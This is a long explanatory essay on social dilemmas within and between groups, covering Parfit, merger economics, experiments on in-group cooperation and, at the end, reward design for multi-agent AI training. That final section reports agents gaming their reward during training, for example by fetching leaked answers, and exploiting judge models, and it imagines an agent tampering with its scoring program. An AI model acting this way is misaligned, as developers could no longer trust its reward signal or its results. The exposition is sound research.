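He concludes that ordinary morality is "directly collectively self-defeating", meaning that when everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person are less well achieved than if nobody had. He proposes that people should ideally give no priority to their own in such cases. If some people refuse, each person should still do this as long as enough others do it for those who take part to do better by their own children than if nobody had taken part.

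Suppose that twelve parents have one child each, and that each contribution takes 10 from the contributor's child and gives every child 2. Compared with no one contributing, the contributors' children break even if five parents contribute and gain 2 each if six do. Each of the six could still have given their own child 8 more by not contributing, so love for their own child doesn't give them a sufficient reason to contribute. This is why Parfit thinks that morality itself has to change.

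Parfit allows for exceptions. In an extreme example, two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. Parents who love their children may be unable to let one of them die to save three strangers. If both parents save their own child, two children survive instead of six. Parfit still thinks it would be better on the whole for parents to have such love. He doesn't extend this excuse to governments, which he thinks should be able to stop giving priority to their own citizens when this would be better for the citizens of every country.

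#### Does self-defeat refute a morality?

One could reply that ordinary morality covers only what each person should do, not what happens if everyone does it. Parfit accepts a similar reply for self-interest, which also does badly in prisoner's dilemmas, because it is a theory of individual rationality. But he thinks that on most views morality must cover how we should all act. Adams (1989) explains in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal* that Parfit finds self-interest and consequentialism can be self-defeating too, but holds that only ordinary morality fails in its own terms as a result.

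In *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, Fullhart (2023) argues that being self-defeating is never in itself a reason to reject a general theory of what people ought to do. He distinguishes comparing one action with its alternatives from comparing a whole set of actions with other sets. It is consistent to say that each parent ought to save their own child and that it would be better if each saved the other's, because these judgments compare different things. Fullhart thinks only the comparison of single actions should guide a decision, because it takes into account what others will actually do. A parent who can't influence the other parent can choose only their own action.

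Fullhart allows that morality may be a special case, as Parfit claims, but he thinks this wouldn't settle what a person should do when morality conflicts with other considerations. He also reports Ryan Preston-Roedder's objection that Parfit considers only the effects of following a moral code and ignores the effects of having one. A code that denied parents any special reason to favour their children might weaken family relationships, and so fail by the standards of the parents it was meant to help. Fullhart himself suggests that if morality is by definition a code for everyone, favouring one's own children may not be part of morality, and Parfit's argument would then not apply to its intended target.

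Parfit's strongest answer to such objections concerns parents who can talk to each other. Each can promise to give no priority to their own child if the other promises the same. Since this is better for both children, ordinary morality itself tells the parents to make the promise and keep it. It would be odd for a morality to recommend this agreement and yet recommend the behaviour it was meant to prevent when the parents can't communicate. But this does not quite refute Fullhart, because a promise changes what the other parent will do, and without one a parent may have no reason to expect the other to cooperate.

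Parfit's revision also applies only when it would better achieve everyone's own aims. It gives the attackers in Weisel and Zultan's one-sided game no reason to stop, since holding back would make their group worse off. Giving them a reason would take a morality in which each person must promote everyone's aims equally. Parfit considers this simpler revision, but he notes that his argument doesn't establish it, because some people would do worse under it.

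### When outsiders respond to sharing

In the examples with twelve agents, full sharing never made a group worse off unless other groups also changed their behavior because their own members were sharing. But in some markets, two firms that share their profits can lose even if all the others stay independent. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1980), in *Losses from Merger*, show how this can happen in Augustin Cournot's model, where each firm chooses how much to produce, taking the output of the others as given, and the price falls as total output rises.

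Suppose three firms produce at no cost, and the price in dollars is 12 minus the total number of units they sell. In equilibrium, each firm produces 3 units, the price is $3, and each earns $9. Now two of the firms merge. If the remaining firm kept producing 3 units, the merged firm would cut its output from 6 units to 4.5. The price would rise to $4.50, and the merged firm would earn $20.25 instead of the $18 the two firms earned separately.

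But the remaining firm responds to the higher price by producing more, which lowers the price and leads the merged firm to cut its output further. At equilibrium, each firm sells 4 units at $4 and earns $16, so the merged firm has lost $2 and the outsider has gained $7. In Salant and colleagues' general formula, the merging firms' joint profit falls from 2/16 to 1/9 of a quantity that depends on demand and cost (144 in this example).

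The merged firm can't avoid the loss just by producing 6 units again, because if the outsider is producing 3, the merged firm would rather produce 4.5, and the outsider knows this. The merged firm could avoid the loss if it could commit to a higher output before the outsider chose. Sharing therefore gives the two firms a reason to produce less, and the outsider takes advantage of this.

Salant and colleagues find that a merger of two firms always loses money if any other firms remain, and that a merger must include at least 80 per cent of the firms to be profitable. These results assume identical firms with constant costs and a price that falls linearly as output rises. A smaller merger can be profitable if it lowers production costs. Some economists would reject the model because firms sophisticated enough to merge might also anticipate how their rivals will react.

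Outsiders respond differently to this merger than to the earlier one between two groups of four. The four agents who stayed out of that merger never contributed, whether or not the others did, so the merged group kept its gain. In the market, the outsider expands at the merged firm's expense. In both cases, the outsiders gain more than the members, so it is hard to persuade anyone to join. Salant and colleagues describe this as the usual problem of cartels.

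#### Counting the customers

The three firms would do better if they all produced less. Suppose each can produce only 2 or 3 units. Each earns $12 if all produce 2 and $9 if all produce 3, but producing 3 is dominant, so the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. They could remove it by merging into one firm, which would sell 6 units at $6 each, and sharing the $36 profit.

If the three firms merged, their customers would pay twice as much per unit and buy less. A customer who would have paid $8 for a unit priced at $3 gains $5 by buying it. Across all units sold, these gains total $40.50 when the firms compete and $18 when all three merge. The merger therefore raises the firms' profits by $9 and costs their customers $22.50.

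The spillover condition gives opposite results depending on whether customers are counted. When three firms each produce 3 units, a firm that cuts its output to 2 loses $1 and adds $3 to the profits of each of the other two. If only firms count, the spillover is $6 and holding back is best for all of them. But the cut also costs customers $8.50, which makes the full spillover −$2.50, so holding back is worse for firms and customers combined. Competition law forbids firms to agree on prices or output in order to keep them in this kind of dilemma. Removing a prisoner's dilemma is good for its players, but it may be bad overall if their cooperation harms other people.

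### People who belong to several groups

All the examples so far put each person in exactly one group. Parfit's list of special obligations includes children, parents, friends, colleagues, patients and fellow citizens, and these groups overlap. A person's colleagues usually have different parents and friends. Overlap can remove a dilemma even when each group is too small to remove it on its own.

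Suppose three companies employ four people each, and the same twelve people also belong to four clubs, each with one member from every company. Everyone counts the payoffs of their colleagues and fellow club members as much as their own. Each person then cares about six people: themselves, three colleagues and two fellow club members. In the example where a contribution costs 10 and gives everyone 2, it gives these six people 12 in total, which exceeds its cost. Everyone therefore contributes, even though no group has more than four members and nobody cares about all twelve people.

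This depends on counting each person once. Radke and colleagues' formula allows an agent to belong to several teams, although they study only teams that don't overlap, and *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023) keeps the same approach, with a separate weight for each team's reward. If each team's reward is the average payoff of its members, a contribution lowers the company's average by 1/2 and the club's by 4/3. An agent that puts all its weight on these two averages won't contribute, because it loses however it divides the weight between them. The agent's own payoff is part of both averages, so its own cost counts more heavily than when it adds up the six people's payoffs.

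Overlapping ties can also restrain a group from harming outsiders. If an action gives 4 to each of four colleagues but takes 10 from the person acting and 3 from each of the other eight people, the company gains 6 in total. Two of those eight belong to the same club as the person acting, and together they lose 6. Someone who counts them equally with colleagues therefore sees no net gain, and would refuse to act if they had one more friend outside the company.

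The same ties can divide the company. An employee with no outside friends will want everyone to act, while an employee with three will refuse, and each will think the other is making the wrong choice. Because their payoffs now differ, the proof that rules out prisoner's dilemmas within a fully sharing group no longer applies to them.

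## Experiments with people in groups

The calculations so far have assumed that members count one another's payoffs in full. Experiments can show how close people come to this and whether their concern ends at the group's boundary. Many such experiments show only favouritism. If someone divides a fixed sum and gives more to a team-mate than to a stranger, the total doesn't change, so there is no dilemma between their groups. To test whether a dilemma has moved to the boundary, researchers need a game in which choices affect outsiders as well as members, and both groups could do better by restraining themselves or helping each other.

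### Playing for team-mates' money

*Individual Behavior and Group Membership* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2007) compared bare group labels with groups whose members had something at stake. Participants played prisoner's dilemmas and a coordination game in which the two players prefer different outcomes. In some conditions a player's own group watched the decision, and in some its members shared part of the payoff. Team-mates who shared the payoff could not influence the choice.

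Charness and colleagues found that group labels alone did not change how people played. When the experimenters made membership salient through an audience or a common payoff, "hosts", who played in front of their own group, became more aggressive, which in a prisoner's dilemma means defecting more. The "guests" tended to become less aggressive.

The running table shows how loyalty could have this effect. Suppose each dollar Row earns also brings a dollar to each of two team-mates, while Column plays alone. Defecting now gains Row's side $3 and still costs Column $3. If Row counts the team-mates' dollars as Row's own, the weight Row must put on Column's dollars before cooperating rises from 1/3 to 1. Someone who values a stranger's dollar at half their own would therefore cooperate when playing alone and defect when playing for a team. If Column also has two team-mates, and Row values their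 dollars as much as Column's, the required weight returns to 1/3. So sharing makes Row more aggressive only if Row thinks more about Row's own side than about the other.

Players also respond to being watched. In *They are watching you*, an earlier related working paper, the experimenters varied whether inactive participants were in the room and whether everyone learned the result immediately. When these bystanders were present, players more often chose the strategy that favoured the bystanders, though delaying the feedback weakened this effect substantially. The bystanders received a share of the outcome in every condition, so concern for their money can't by itself explain the difference. Players may have wanted their group's approval, or may have found it easier to remember people they could see.

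*Individual behavior and group membership* (2008), a comment on the 2007 study, finds that common payoffs also affect an investment decision with no opponent and no other group. Some of the hosts' aggression may therefore come from handling other people's money rather than from their attitude to outsiders.

These experiments are good evidence that shared payoffs can change how people treat outsiders when a group label alone doesn't. They can't show whether sharing payoffs also ends conflict inside the group, because the team-mates in the audience had no decisions to make.

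### Favouring members without a common payoff

Psychologists have more often studied groups with no formal sharing. Charness and Chen (2020), in *Social Identity, Group Behavior, and Teams*, describe the usual method, which Henri Tajfel and colleagues used in a 1971 experiment. The experimenters assign people to groups meant to be as meaningless as possible. Each person then divides points between anonymous members of both groups, and people tend to give more to members of their own group.

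Rabbie, Schot and Visser objected that the group label alone may not explain why Tajfel's participants favoured their own group. The participants also depended on one another, because each received whatever points the others allocated. *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* sets out this objection and describes a test by Locksley, Ortiz and Hepburn. When these researchers told participants that the other group had favoured them in earlier trials and their own group had not, the participants stopped favouring their own group.

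*Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* reports that Toshio Yamagishi and his co-workers repeated Tajfel's task in two versions. In one, participants received what others allocated to them, as in the original. In the other, they received a fixed amount, whatever others allocated. Favouritism appeared only in the first version. People who simply wanted their own group to do well should have favoured it in both, so Yamagishi proposed that people favour members of their own group because they expect those members to favour them.

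*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014), a meta-analysis of many studies, found that people cooperated more with members of their own group than with outsiders, by 0.32 standard deviations on average. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a random person facing a member cooperates more than a random person facing an outsider about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference.

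In-group favouritism was 0.42 standard deviations in situations such as social dilemmas, where people depend on each other, and 0.19 in situations such as dictator games, where one person divides money and the other receives it. The pooled figure suggests that a little favouritism remains in dictator games, although *The Destructive Effect of Ingroup Competition on Ingroup Favoritism* describes it as absent. Expected reciprocity therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of in-group favouritism.

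Balliet and colleagues also found stronger favouritism when both people knew they were in the same group than when only one of them knew. If I know that you're in my group but you don't know that I'm in yours, I have just as much reason to care about you, but no reason to expect you to favour me. *Group membership team preferences and expectations* reports a similar result from a prisoner's dilemma with more than two levels of cooperation. Group identity consistently raised cooperation only when membership was common knowledge. When just one player knew, its effect was inconsistent, and one of the three methods for creating a group identity failed altogether.

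These results count against the idea that group labels produce unconditional concern for members, but not against team reasoning, because Gold and Sugden's version also requires common knowledge that the players identify with the group. A team reasoner who thinks her partner doesn't know they are on the same team has little reason to expect him to do his part.

An expectation of reciprocity does not remove a prisoner's dilemma either, but it can help players like the guilty ones described earlier, who cooperate if they think their partner is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. A shared label could raise their estimate above 50 per cent, while a stranger's lack of the label leaves it below. They would then cooperate inside the group and defect outside it, even though they feel the same about members and strangers.

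Balliet and colleagues attribute people's greater cooperation with members of their own group to favouring members, not to hostility towards outsiders. *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (Romano, Balliet and colleagues, 2017) also found that people were more motivated to trust and cooperate with members than to harm outsiders. Concern for reputation raised cooperation with both groups, so it may offset some of the favouritism.

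### Talking to one group and paying another

Robyn Dawes, Alphons van de Kragt and John Orbell came closer to a dilemma between groups in *Not Me or Thee but We* (1988). They randomly divided fourteen strangers into two groups of seven. Each person could keep $6 or give it away. The experimenters doubled any money given away and shared it among either the other members of the giver's group or the members of the other group, depending on the condition. Some groups could talk before deciding.

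Givers got none of their own money back, so keeping it was the dominant choice for anyone who cared only about their own earnings. But if all fourteen gave, they would average $12 each instead of $6, whichever group received the money. Full sharing among the seven members of a group would have removed the dilemma when the money stayed in that group, because each gift would have cost the group $6 and brought it $12. When the money went to the other group, full sharing within each group would have left a dilemma between the two groups.

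Discussion raised giving sharply when the money stayed in the group, but much less when it went to the other group. The effect of discussion was therefore mainly limited to the people who had talked to each other, since a general feeling that generosity is right should have helped both groups.

Dawes and his colleagues attributed this to group identity, but people who talk can also make promises and learn what the others intend to do. Both matter most when the people who talked are the ones who will receive the money. So this experiment is good evidence that cooperation can stop at the group's boundary even when extending it would make everyone richer, but weaker evidence about why it stops there.

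### When helping the group harms another

In Bornstein's intergroup prisoner's dilemma, a contribution helps the contributor's group and harms the rival group. In *Cooperation in Intergroup and Single-Group Social Dilemmas* (1994), Gary Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef compared this game, played by two groups of three, with an ordinary dilemma played by a single group of three. Individual players had the same incentives in both games, but they contributed more when there was a rival group.

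The extra contributions lowered the two groups' combined earnings. This matches the case in which loyalty creates a dilemma that selfish people would not have faced. Unlike the members in the theory, however, real members contributed only some of the time.

It's hard to know from this game why people contribute, because helping one's own group and harming the other are the same action. Nir Halevy, Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv separated the two in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict* (2008). They gave each member a choice of two pools. Contributing to either helped the member's own group at a personal cost, but contributing to one also harmed the other group.

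Participants contributed almost exclusively to the pool that harmed nobody. Letting group members talk among themselves before the game increased contributions to that pool but not to the harmful one.

One common way to model group identity, used by the economist Moses Shayo and reviewed by Charness and Chen, assumes that people value their group's status, which depends on how the group compares with others. If that comparison were mainly about money, contributors should have preferred the harmful pool, which widened the gap between the groups and cost no more. Participants behaved more as if they wanted their own group to have more money and cared little about the gap. Such loyalty leads to conflict when the only available way to help one's group hurts another, so an outsider who wants less conflict could look for ways members can help their group without harming others.

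Weisel and Zultan ran the three games described in the previous section, in which contributions could harm both groups, one group or neither. They found that contributions depended on whether the other group could harm the contributor's group, but not on whether contributing harmed the other group. The description of the threat also mattered, as people contributed more if they saw it as a threat to their group and less if they saw it as a threat to themselves.

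Weisel and Zultan's participants did not hold back to spare outsiders, even though Halevy's participants avoided harming them. This is probably because Halevy's participants could avoid harm without making their own group worse off, while in Weisel and Zultan's games, sparing the other group meant giving up a benefit to one's own.

Earlier contact between the groups may also affect cooperation. Cason, Lau and Mui (2019), in *Prior Interaction, Identity, and Cooperation in the Inter-Group Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied how success in an earlier interaction affects cooperation when groups then play the game once. Earlier success does not change the later game's payoffs. If it makes groups more cooperative, people may have come to see both groups as "us", or each group may just expect better behaviour from the other.

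*In‐Group Versus Out‐Group Preferences in Intergroup Conflict* (2025) notes that most studies separating concern for one's own group from attitudes to the other group have used artificial categories. People may feel much more hostility when the groups have a history with each other, so it would be rash to conclude from Halevy's experiment that real conflicts involve little of it.

#### Are groups more competitive than individuals?

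In *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003), Tim Wildschut and colleagues reviewed 130 comparisons between pairs of individuals and pairs of groups playing a prisoner's dilemma, with each group choosing a single action. They found that groups were generally more competitive than individuals, which psychologists call the discontinuity effect.

The effect was larger when:

- the members of a group made one decision together instead of deciding separately;
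- the two sides could communicate freely;
- their interests conflicted severely;
- the opponent was free to choose, or the experimenter made it cooperate, instead of returning whatever the group had done.

Wildschut and colleagues explain these results by greed and fear. Groups are more willing than individuals to exploit an opponent and more worried that the opponent will exploit them. When the opponent always copies the group's last choice, the group can't exploit it for long and has less to fear from it, so the difference between groups and individuals shrinks.

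This is discouraging, because even if members overcome every conflict among themselves, their group may handle a conflict with another group worse than two individuals would handle theirs. But shared payoffs are only one difference between a group and an individual. Members can also encourage each other, hide behind a joint decision, or hear an argument for defecting that they wouldn't have thought of alone. Comparing groups with individuals doesn't separate these causes. To isolate the effect of sharing, experimenters would need to vary how groups divide their earnings while keeping the way they make decisions the same.

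### A local account and a world account

People usually belong to a small group inside a larger one, and can contribute to either. In *Globalization and Human Cooperation* (2009), Nancy Buchan and colleagues studied this choice with people from the general populations of Argentina, Iran, Italy, Russia, South Africa and the United States. Participants divided tokens between a personal account, a local account shared by four people, and a world account shared by twelve people, made up of the local four and two groups from other countries. The experimenters doubled tokens in the local account and tripled those in the world account, then divided each shared account equally among its members.

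| Where one token goes | Contributor gets | Local group gets in total | All twelve get in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal account | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Local account | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| World account | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |

A selfish player keeps every token, and a player who counts all twelve people equally puts every token in the world account. A player who fully shares payoffs with the local group uses the local account, even though everyone would get 3 per token if all chose the world account and 2 if all chose local ones. Moving a token from the local to the world account lowers the local group's total payoff by 1 and raises outsiders' total by 2, so such a player should move it only if they value outsiders' payoffs more than half as much as members'.

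This design suits the title question especially well because it can show people solving the local dilemma while leaving the larger one in place. Buchan and colleagues found that people contributed more to the world account if they lived in more globalized countries or were personally more involved in global networks. This fits the idea that contact with distant people widens the group with which people cooperate. But countries also differ in wealth and institutions, and cooperative people may be more likely to seek foreign contacts.

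*Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation* (2011), a later analysis by Buchan, Marilynn Brewer and colleagues, found that people who identified more with the world as a whole contributed more to the world account, even after accounting for how much they expected others to contribute. Expected reciprocity therefore doesn't explain all of this cooperation, but the correlation doesn't show that identification caused people to contribute more.

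In other experiments with nested groups, people whom a separate test classified as prosocial favoured their own group only when this did not harm the other group, while individualists favoured it in either case. Favouritism appeared even when cooperating with everyone would have produced more in total, and giving participants an extra mental task didn't change the results. Unlike participants in Weisel and Zultan's games, the prosocial people avoided harming outsiders, so that earlier result may not apply to everyone.

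Experimenters can sometimes influence which group people have in mind. In experiments from 1984, Roderick Kramer and Marilynn Brewer found that people took more care of a common resource when the experimenters emphasized an identity they all shared than when they emphasized one that divided them. But people may also choose a group for its money. Charness and Chen describe a public-goods game in which participants had first solved anagrams in teams whose members succeeded or failed together. Some participants then received more money to play with than others. When they could choose whom to play with, the richer ones tended to join other rich players instead of their team-mates. The shared task still greatly increased contributions.

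### Testing for team reasoning

In most of these experiments, someone who cares about fellow members and someone who reasons as a member of a team would make the same choice. Hi-Lo doesn't easily distinguish team reasoning from its rivals either, because a player who assumes her partner chooses at random will also choose "high".

Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022), in *Testing team reasoning*, used games in which these two ways of thinking lead to different choices. Two players see the same six cards, but in different positions. Each card shows how many points it is worth, and the players earn those points only if they both pick that same card. They can't talk to each other or distinguish cards with the same number.

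Suppose the cards show 10, 10, 10, 9, 9 and 1. If both players pick a 10, they match one time in three and expect 3.3 points. If both pick a 9, they match half the time and expect 4.5. If both pick the 1, they always match but get only 1 point. A team reasoner therefore picks a 9. A player who expects her partner to pick at random should pick a 10, because she has the same one-in-six chance of matching with any card. Caring about the partner doesn't affect this choice, because the two players always earn the same amount.

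In the first experiment, 632 British and American students played ten such games online with strangers. The researchers tried to make half the students think of the pair as "we". These students read a text full of words like "we" and "our", had a partner of the same nationality and political preference, and entered a lottery that would triple either both partners' winnings or neither's. The researchers called the other player their "partner", but used "the other person" with the remaining students.

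The treatment had no detectable effect. Participants rated their closeness to the other player by choosing among pictures of two overlapping circles, and the average rating was 3.28 with the treatment and 3.12 without it. Participants who received the treatment made slightly fewer choices consistent with team reasoning, averaging 4.82 out of 10 compared with 4.94. Across all participants, those who felt closer to the other player tended to make more of these choices, but the correlation was 0.18, so closeness accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in choices.

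The second, laboratory experiment had 220 participants, who each came with a friend. The researchers assigned people to play twenty games with either their friend or a stranger. Friends rated their closeness at 4.53 on average and strangers at 2.20, but friends made 10.04 choices consistent with team reasoning and strangers made 9.63, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Friends picked the same card in 4.6 of the twenty games and strangers in 5.2, while random choices would have matched in about 3.3.

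Closeness again correlated with team reasoning among strangers (0.25) but not among friends, whose choices instead followed what they expected their partner to do. Those expectations did not help them much, because friends were no better than strangers at judging whether their partner cared more about matching or about points.

Thom and colleagues also classified participants by their pattern of choices, and 46 per cent of those playing with strangers counted as team reasoners, compared with only 21 per cent of those playing with friends. This result deserves some caution because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data, and the average number of team-reasoning choices was almost the same in both conditions. Those classified as team reasoners did not feel significantly closer to their partners than other participants did.

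The results count against any simple version of the claim that group identification produces team reasoning, because friends did not use team reasoning more often than strangers. The researchers suggest that people rely on a sense of "we" when they know little about their partner, and that when they know more, they rely on predictions of what the partner will do. They acknowledge that people may instead be responding to different ideas of what an unsophisticated partner would do, without any team reasoning.

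Both players in these games always earned the same amount, so neither had any temptation to defect. The games can help explain how people coordinate once sharing has aligned their interests, but they can't show whether identification overcomes a prisoner's dilemma. Thom and colleagues mention a more relevant test, by Simon Gächter and others, in a game where players' interests partly conflict. Closeness between players affected their behaviour more than a simple theory of concern for others could explain. This may reflect a change in reasoning, but closer players may also have expected more cooperation.

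It is also unclear whether closeness leads to team reasoning or the reverse. Thom and colleagues measured closeness after the games, so trying to coordinate with a stranger may have made people feel closer to that stranger. They reject the idea that team reasoning causes closeness, because friends felt close whether or not they used it. But friends had other reasons to feel close, so this doesn't rule out such an effect among strangers. De Dreu and colleagues (2023) argue from a broader analysis of group cooperation that social identification probably results from cooperating rather than causing it. If they are right, getting people to cooperate on something easy may do more to widen a group than telling them they already belong to the same one.

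## What AI systems share when they are trained together

Researchers can only estimate how much people care about the other members of their groups. Developers of AI systems write the rewards themselves, so it may seem that they can simply decide whether their agents share payoffs. But a "shared objective" among several AI agents can mean any of four things:

- The agents run on the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds.
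- The developer scores every agent with the same formula, applied to that agent's own results.
- The developer computes one team reward and gives it to every agent.
- A user gives all the agents the same instructions.

Only the team reward directly gives the agents the same payoff in training.

### Copies of one model can be in a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two copies of a model play the running game, and the developer rewards each copy for its own score. Each copy gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so this is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Identical weights and a shared reward rule don't change this, because the rule rewards each copy for a different score.

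Training typically runs the agents many times and makes a choice more likely if the reward that followed it was above average. Suppose both copies cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating lowers a copy's own score whatever the other copy does, so training reduces *p*. But each copy's expected score is 1 + 2*p*, so as *p* falls from 1 to 0, both scores fall from 3 to 1. The copies would learn to cooperate if the developer instead tried slightly different values of *p* on both at once and kept the value that scored best. Identical weights can help only if the training method changes both copies' behaviour together and selects for the joint result.

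Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, found a similar conflict among copies of a small language model. Four agents each had a private number and could message each other, and the task was to submit a list of all four numbers in order. Trained teams succeeded 93 per cent of the time when a correct list from any agent earned all four the same reward, but 13 per cent of the time when each agent was rewarded only for its own list. Under individual rewards, teams failed because agents waited for the others' numbers and many never sent their own.

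With two agents, the version with individual rewards is only just a prisoner's dilemma. Sending a number doesn't help the sender, and the tokens it uses (the pieces of text that a language model writes) slightly reduce the reward for a success, so T is slightly above R. But an agent that receives no number fails whether or not it sent its own, so P equals S. Staying silent is therefore never worse than sending, and is slightly better when the other agent sends. Jha and colleagues trained each version only once, so the exact success rates may not be reliable, but the gap between them is large.

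Identical weights may also give agents the same goals after training. Whether this removes a dilemma depends on whether the goals refer to the agent itself. Two copies of Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer in the same universe would rank all outcomes the same way, because neither cares which of them makes the paperclips. Two copies that each want a high score for themselves would rank some outcomes differently. They might still cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if each expected the other to reason exactly as it does, but the payoffs would be unchanged.

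A user's instructions can be ambiguous in the same way. If the user tells both agents in the running game to "get as many points as you can", each follows the instruction by defecting. Adding "between you" gives them a common goal, provided both follow the instruction.

### A team reward need not produce a team goal

A team reward makes cooperation dominant in the running game, but agents trained on it may not value the team's result. They may never see the reward, and training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high reward, whatever the agent's reason for it.

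Training on the team reward could produce several kinds of agent:

- one that tries to raise the total for everyone in the game;
- one that tries to help copies of itself and nobody else;
- one that cooperates out of habit;
- one that tries to get a high number from whatever program does the scoring.

An AI system might aim to help only its copies, to raise the total payoff, or to get a high score. All three kinds would cooperate with a copy in training, so they would receive the same reward. They might behave differently afterwards. Paired with an unfamiliar agent, a system that helps only its copies would defect, while one that raises the total payoff would cooperate. One that wants a high score might tamper with the scoring program if it could.

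In another of Jha and colleagues' tasks, agents searched a branching set of rooms for an exit that any of them could find alone. Teams trained on individual rewards did about as well as teams trained on a team reward, because reports from team-mates helped each agent reach the exit itself. An observer could not tell from success rates alone which reward a team had been trained on, let alone what its agents would pursue elsewhere.

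The reward that agents receive may also fail to measure what the developer wanted. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes agents that frequently tried to earn reward in unintended ways during training, for example by obtaining leaked answers from servers that distribute software. Members of a team of such agents would have identical payoffs, so they would all favor cheating that raised their reward.

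A team reward sets the agents' payoffs in training but not their utilities, which reflect how the agents themselves rank outcomes. The proof that identical payoffs rule out a prisoner's dilemma therefore applies to the training game, but it applies to the agents people later use only if those agents rank outcomes by the team reward.

### Which agent earned the reward?

A team reward also makes it harder to teach each agent what it did well or badly, a problem researchers call credit assignment. *LangMARL* (2026) describes it as deriving a learning signal for each agent from a shared reward.

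Suppose the two copies in the running game cooperate a quarter of the time, so the team reward averages 1.5. In the next game, Row cooperates and Column defects. Their scores of 0 and 4 give a team reward of 2, which is above average, so training makes both actions more likely, including Column's defection, even though the reward would have been 3 if Column had cooperated. Over many games these errors cancel out, because cooperating always raises the team reward by 1.

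A developer needs more games to detect one agent's contribution in a larger team. If *n* agents each cooperate at random half of the time, and every agent's choice affects the team reward equally, the effect of one agent's choice is 2/√(*n* − 1) times the standard deviation that the other agents' choices produce. This ratio is 2 for two agents, about 0.6 for twelve and 0.2 for 101. The number of games needed to detect the contribution equally well is therefore roughly proportional to the number of other agents.

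An agent can contribute nothing and still receive a reward when its team succeeds. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) calls such agents "lazy". In its experiments with agents that take turns on a problem, lazy agents produced empty responses or copied what the other agent had written.

This differs from free-riding in a public-goods game, where a player keeps the money it doesn't contribute. A lazy agent on a team reward gets the same reward as its team-mates, so it gains nothing at their expense. It stays lazy because the team succeeds often enough without it, and training strengthens whatever it was doing when the team succeeded. Doing little is sometimes the right choice. For example, Jha and colleagues reduce the team reward by up to a quarter as the team uses more tokens, so an agent with nothing useful to add should stay quiet.

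One remedy is to estimate what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) does this by going back to one agent's decision, trying an alternative and letting the rest of the team continue to the end. In the game above, replacing Column's defection with cooperation would raise the team reward from 2 to 3, so the defection gets a credit of −1. Replacing Row's cooperation with defection would lower the team reward from 2 to 1, so the cooperation gets +1. The agents still learn to raise the team reward, and the dilemma doesn't return. But rerunning the team's work for every decision could take a lot of computation when a task has thousands of steps.

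*COSAC* (2026) estimates each agent's individual credit by grouping similar answers. It tested this on teams of four small language models that answered science questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. When the reward depended on agreeing on the correct answer, the final team reward averaged 0.91, compared with 0.84 for another training method. When the reward depended on individual correctness instead, the other method scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error. Estimating individual credit may therefore matter most when agents depend on each other.

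Developers can also have another model judge each agent's work, but this can go wrong if agents learn to exploit the judge's scores. In the study of lazy agents, training collapsed after about 30 steps when a separate model scored each turn. The study attributes the collapse to this kind of exploitation.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, use a judge only to filter the team's credit. A main agent sends sub-agents to research parts of a question, and a judge that knows the correct answer rates each report as helpful, neutral or harmful. If the team does well, sub-agents with harmful reports get no credit, and if it does badly, those with helpful reports get no penalty. The others receive the full team signal. On a set of difficult web searches, this filtering raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points compared with giving it to every sub-agent.

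The filter never rewards a sub-agent when the team does badly. But the sub-agent then avoids a penalty if the judge rates its report highly, even if the main agent can't use the report. The agents' payoffs are therefore no longer identical, and a developer may have to accept some difference to train useful sub-agents.

### Who receives which reward in current systems

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) covers 84 papers and systems up to May 2026 and classifies 51 of them by the type of reward they used. Fifteen used a mixture of rewards, ten used a shared reward and four used individual rewards. Most of the rest rewarded particular roles, checked intermediate steps or scored how well a system divided the work. Zhang chose the entries to illustrate a classification and warns that the counts don't show how common each method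 is in the field.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) comes close to pure sharing. A "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, all running on the same weights, and the agents communicate through a message board. The researchers train every agent on the total reward the agents earn on a task, without estimating what each one contributed. Average scores on 16 tests rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent during training. The reward also includes a penalty for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allows, which gives the CEO a reason to hire specialists it doesn't need.

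Other developers train only the orchestrator, the agent that divides a task and assigns the parts. Moonshot AI describes a trainable orchestrator for its Kimi models that directs up to 100 sub-agents in parallel, while the sub-agents stay frozen, or unchanged, during this stage of training. According to Zarov and colleagues, Moonshot chose this method because joint training was unstable and made it unclear which agents deserved credit. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) adds that the orchestrator received an extra reward for completed subtasks, to keep it from launching many sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly. The developers reduced this reward to zero during training. *E³-Orch* (2026) also trains only the orchestrator and treats the agents that carry out its plans as part of the environment.

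| System | Who learns | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | All agents | One team reward, based on whether any agent succeeds and how many tokens the team uses |
| Zarov and colleagues | The CEO and all specialists | One team reward, based on the total that all agents earn |
| Wu and colleagues | The main agent and sub-agents | Team reward for the main agent; the same reward, filtered by a judge, for sub-agents |
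| *Kimi K2.5* | The orchestrator only | Reward for the task, plus temporary rewards for working in parallel |
| *E³-Orch* | The orchestrator only | Reward for task performance, low cost and complete plans |

A frozen sub-agent receives no reward at this stage, so it doesn't share a payoff with the orchestrator. It keeps the behaviour it learned earlier, and the orchestrator learns to use that behaviour. Wu and colleagues also warn that if the developer later uses the newly trained model for the sub-agents as well, the orchestrator will be directing sub-agents that differ from those it trained with.

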